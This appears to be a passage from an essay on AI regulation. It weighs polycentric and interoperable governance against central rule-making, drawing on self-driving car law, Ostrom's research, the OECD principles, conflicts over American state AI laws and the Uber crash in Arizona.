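Security remains the largest gap. The EU's Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The American instructions of 2025 also leave out national security systems. If an intelligence agency's program flagged the woman, she would not get an explanation under either set of rules.

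## The case for polycentric and interoperable rules

A company that sells AI systems in Europe, China and the United States has to follow three bodies of law that only partly overlap. Shackelford and Dockery wanted nested governance, in which many regulators keep their own powers but build on each other's work. They preferred this to the tidier option of a single regulator with one set of rules, and they gave special attention to self-driving cars.

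### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars suit the argument because many authorities already have a say in driving. Someone has to decide whether a car is safe enough to sell, whether it can use a particular road, and who pays when it hits a cyclist. An engineer at a national safety agency can judge a car's sensors but probably doesn't know which streets local fire engines need.

Old laws also get in the way of driverless cars and crewless ships. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Maas's book on the global governance of AI, gives two examples. Traffic law in many places makes it a crime to leave a car unattended, and maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel. A transport ministry is more likely to know about such rules than a general AI regulator is.

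Shackelford and Dockery see the variety of governments, industries and users involved as both an opportunity and a problem. Their article also covers how companies and international bodies govern AI, and H2O's online casebook *AI and the Law* assigns law students three of the article's sections as an overview of that subject.

American regulation of autonomous cars is still split. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), states handle licensing, insurance and road rules, while cities deal with traffic flow and emergency response. California has strict testing requirements, and Arizona and Texas are more permissive. In 2026 members of the House of Representatives introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would put the federal road safety agency in charge of standards for automated driving and override state laws on the subject, according to The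 Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026).

The EU has had common technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, but its member states still write their own traffic laws. Germany has let driverless vehicles operate in approved areas since 2021.

*Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025) describes China's use of closed-course and open-road tests, compulsory data recorders and local pilot zones for self-driving cars. If a car crashes while driving itself, the law presumes that the driver is responsible. This spares the victim from finding a fault in the software, but the driver may not understand the software either.

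### Why many centres might do better than one

The argument for polycentric governance begins with the fact that AI crosses borders and sectors. The same language model may draft a lease in Ohio and answer a patient's question in Seoul. But this fact supports a single world regulator at least as well as it supports many small ones.

The argument therefore also depends on the premise that no single body has enough authority or knowledge. The point about authority is plainly true between countries, since nobody can give orders to both Washington and Beijing. It is much weaker within a country, because Congress could override most state AI laws and China's leaders can overrule a city.

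The point about knowledge has better support. In the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments in Indianapolis and other American cities. Small and medium-sized departments generally did better than large ones at patrolling similar neighbourhoods, while crime laboratories worked better when many departments shared them. A similar division might suit AI regulation. Testing the largest models takes scarce experts and expensive computers, so it makes sense to do it in a few places, but deciding whether a benefits office should use a program to pick out claimants takes knowledge of that office.

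Policing is still an easier case than AI, because residents can see whether a patrol car turns up. The shared fisheries and water supplies that Ostrom later studied are also easier, because their users often know each other and can spot a cheat. The maker of an AI system may be on another continent, and people nearby may not notice that it has broken a rule.

Another premise is that many centres can experiment and learn. Shackelford and colleagues mention Stockton, California, which they call the first American city with a strategy on AI and the future of work. From 2019, a basic income trial there gave 125 residents $500 a month, though the article wrongly says the trial had 500 residents. Other cities could learn from the trial because researchers compared the recipients with a control group and the mayor founded a network through which those cities started their own trials.

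But local experiments don't require independent local governments. In *Techno-Federalism*, Wu quotes the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann on how Chinese officials develop local policy models while top leaders decide which ones spread. Independence also lets local governments pursue policies that the national government dislikes or ignores. Portland, Oregon, for example, banned private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public, without waiting for Congress to act.

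The last premise is that many centres do better than one if they communicate and coordinate. Shackelford and colleagues rely here on Elinor Ostrom's work on trust, and they add the warnings about gridlock and splintering discussed earlier. Most of the argument depends on the centres communicating and coordinating. This condition also makes the theory hard to test, because Vincent Ostrom's definition already requires the centres to take account of one another. If they ignore each other and things go badly, a defender can say that the system was never polycentric.

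A fairer test would define coordination in advance, for instance as regulators sharing accident reports or accepting each other's safety tests. Researchers could then check whether places that do this have fewer accidents or lower compliance costs than places that don't. Neither of Shackelford's two main articles includes such a test.

Even limited coordination might be worth having. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that it reduces uncertainty about how others will respond in a crisis, and that lasting arrangements often start locally and grow as trust builds. It also concedes that rivalry makes governments less willing to share what they know about dangerous weaknesses. *Architecture Without an Architect?* is less hopeful about international efforts. The reviewer accepts that many institutions can experiment and learn from each other, but calls Maas's view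 "very glass-half full" at a time when international law has so little legitimacy.

### The proposals of 2022

Shackelford and colleagues suggest building on what governments have already agreed. They start with the principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in 2019. There are five:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
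- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Forty governments had signed up by the time of the article, and the G20, which includes China and Russia, had endorsed the principles too.

The principles aren't binding, and they are as broad as those in the national strategies. But the OECD's work has shaped legislation in at least one case. The EU based the AI Act's definition of an AI system closely on the OECD's. A shared definition is a modest achievement, but it helps because regulators can't easily compare their rules if they disagree about what the rules cover.

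The authors also want to expand the Global Partnership on AI, which fourteen countries and the EU launched in June 2020. The partnership set up working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and commercial uses. China wasn't a founding member, so it included only two of the three powers in *Governing AI*. In 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's work on AI.

The authors propose a common aim of sustainable development, which meets present needs without making it harder for future generations to meet theirs. They cite a 2020 study which found that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets under the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and hinder 59, so at least 24 targets must be on both lists. This aim may bring governments into negotiations, but because AI can both help and hinder it, agreeing on it won't settle which systems to allow.

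Most of the article's "next steps" are proposals for research. The authors want to compare national strategies with those of cities and states, especially in federations such as the United States and Australia. They also suggest checking how far companies' own AI rules overlap with their country's strategy, as a sign of how much companies and governments talk to each other. Overlap could equally mean that the companies wrote the strategy, so researchers would have to find out who influenced whom, which case studies on topics such as deepfakes could help them do.

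Finally, they ask whether countries should replace separate AI and cybersecurity strategies with one strategy for data and the internet. They fear that policymakers will otherwise keep reacting to one new technology after another. They have a point, since a leak of medical records is much the same problem whether or not an AI system caused it. But some problems with AI aren't mainly about data or the internet. A self-driving car can misjudge a cyclist's speed even if the company collected all its data lawfully and nobody hacked the car.

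### Rules that fit together

Shackelford and colleagues write about coordination and common norms, while much of the more recent work on the same problem is about interoperability. Rules are interoperable if a company can comply with all of them at once, or if one country can recognise another's, even when the rules differ. Chin and colleagues call legal interoperability a "third way" between fragmentation and harmonisation. Their report for the United Nations University compares China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, paid for the report, and interoperable rules would help a company like that sell abroad.

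The United Kingdom and South Korea both use UN rules on vehicle cybersecurity, so a car manufacturer can prepare much of the same evidence for both. The countries in the report differ more on liability after a crash. China presumes that the driver is liable, while Singapore relies on its existing common law, with compulsory insurance and data recorders. Chin and colleagues recommend more harmonised liability rules, but the case for these is weaker than for shared cybersecurity tests. A car needs the same protection against hackers in Seoul as in London, but who should pay for an injury depends partly on what insurance and public healthcare already cover.

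Governments can recognize each other's rules without having identical laws. The EU has decided that South Korea protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there without extra safeguards. Korea had to offer comparable protection, but it didn't have to copy European law.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) warns that incompatible national rules raise the cost of compliance and weaken governance. But coordination also takes work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), which also draws on Ostrom, concedes that there are many initiatives and few people to staff them. A small country may have to miss some meetings. The same report predicts that countries skilled at mutual recognition could gain disproportionate influence. Interoperable rules may therefore reflect the views of those with the resources to attend.

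The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* takes a more relaxed view. It argues that fragmentation will last and that companies gain influence over AI by getting good at dealing with it. That may well be true of companies with large legal departments, but it is less useful to a start-up or to a person who wants to know which regulator to complain to.

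### The dispute over American state laws

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and that almost 150 became law. They object to grouping all the bills as "AI legislation" because the bills cover matters as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI systems. The totals therefore exaggerate the conflict between state laws. A company can easily obey one state's law on deepfakes and another's on hiring software, but it has a problem when two states require different tests or notices for the same product.

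President Trump wants a single federal standard. National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) summarises a December 2025 executive order that targets state regulation, partly by using federal funding as pressure. But an executive order can't repeal state laws, and Congress has been reluctant to override them. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

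In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a nationwide framework. WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation in Washington, expects that overriding state laws will require the two parties to compromise.

R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that a patchwork of state laws does more harm to AI than to trade in pencils or pork bellies. The argument is strongest for software that a company offers everywhere at once. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) objects that a moratorium would let companies keep lobbying Washington while leaving state representatives unable to help their constituents.

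Nested governance would allow a federal law, preferably one that sets a minimum and lets states go further. Banning state rules and putting little in their place would remove the smaller centres of governance without creating the larger framework. American car emissions law shows a compromise. For decades, California could seek permission to set stricter limits than the federal ones, and other states could choose between the two, so carmakers faced at most two standards rather than fifty. But the arrangement depended on continued support in Washington, and in 2025 Congress cancelled several of California's permissions.

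### Companies that choose the weakest regulator

If regulators differ, a company may go to the most lenient one. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because the company had refused to get a testing permit. Uber took the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. In March 2018 one of them killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Federal investigators mainly blamed the inattentive safety driver, but they listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

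Wu argues that this sort of pressure is more general. In both the United States and China, technology companies act as co-regulators and use local protectionism and differences between jurisdictions to advance their interests. Wu thinks this is why both countries are moving towards fragmented governance. If so, companies have exploited and encouraged some of the growth in the number of centres, so that growth isn't good evidence that governments are learning from each other.

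*From Firms to Computation* (2025) replies that many centres are harder to capture than one because a company has to win over more people. This is right if the company needs permission from every centre. If it needs permission from only one, extra centres make capture easier, because each is another chance to find a weak regulator.

The better reply is to apply rules where people use a product, wherever the company is based. A carmaker can test in Arizona, but it still has to satisfy California before it sells rides in San Francisco. The EU's AI Act works similarly for systems sold in Europe. Agreements to recognise another country's rules can also set a minimum standard, as the EU's data arrangement with South Korea does. None of this would have protected Herzberg, because the car that killed her was still being tested. It also does little about a dangerous model that a lab trains in a permissive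 country and releases for anyone to download. For risks like these, the centres need a common minimum standard from the start.

### Disagreement and democracy

Another objection is that rules can fit together too well. In *Interoperable AI Regulation*, Raso traces interoperability back to computing and digital government, and finds a preference for harmony over discord and for consistency over plurality. That preference makes sense for databases that need to exchange records, but Raso argues that legislation serves a different purpose. It is a "boundary object" that different communities use to make sense of a complicated matter and communicate about it, which requires them to disagree.

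Suppose a parliament wants to ban the program that keeps selecting the woman at the benefits office, and officials reply that the ban would make the country's rules less compatible with those of its trading partners. This may be a good reason to hesitate, but it has no bearing on whether the program treats her fairly. If governments treat compatibility as a goal in itself, they can end up debating trade instead of her rights.

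The best answer is for countries to share methods and leave the choices to their legislatures. For example, countries could agree on how to report a program's error rates for different groups, while each parliament decides which rates have to be equal. Raso's distinction between statutes and regulations allows this, since the objection is mainly about what statutes are for.

The line is hard to maintain in practice because someone has to decide which groups to report on and how large a difference is worth mentioning, and those decisions affect what a parliament notices. A shared method is therefore safer if each country can add to it. The reports would be somewhat less consistent, but a parliament could still ask about a group that the other countries had left out.
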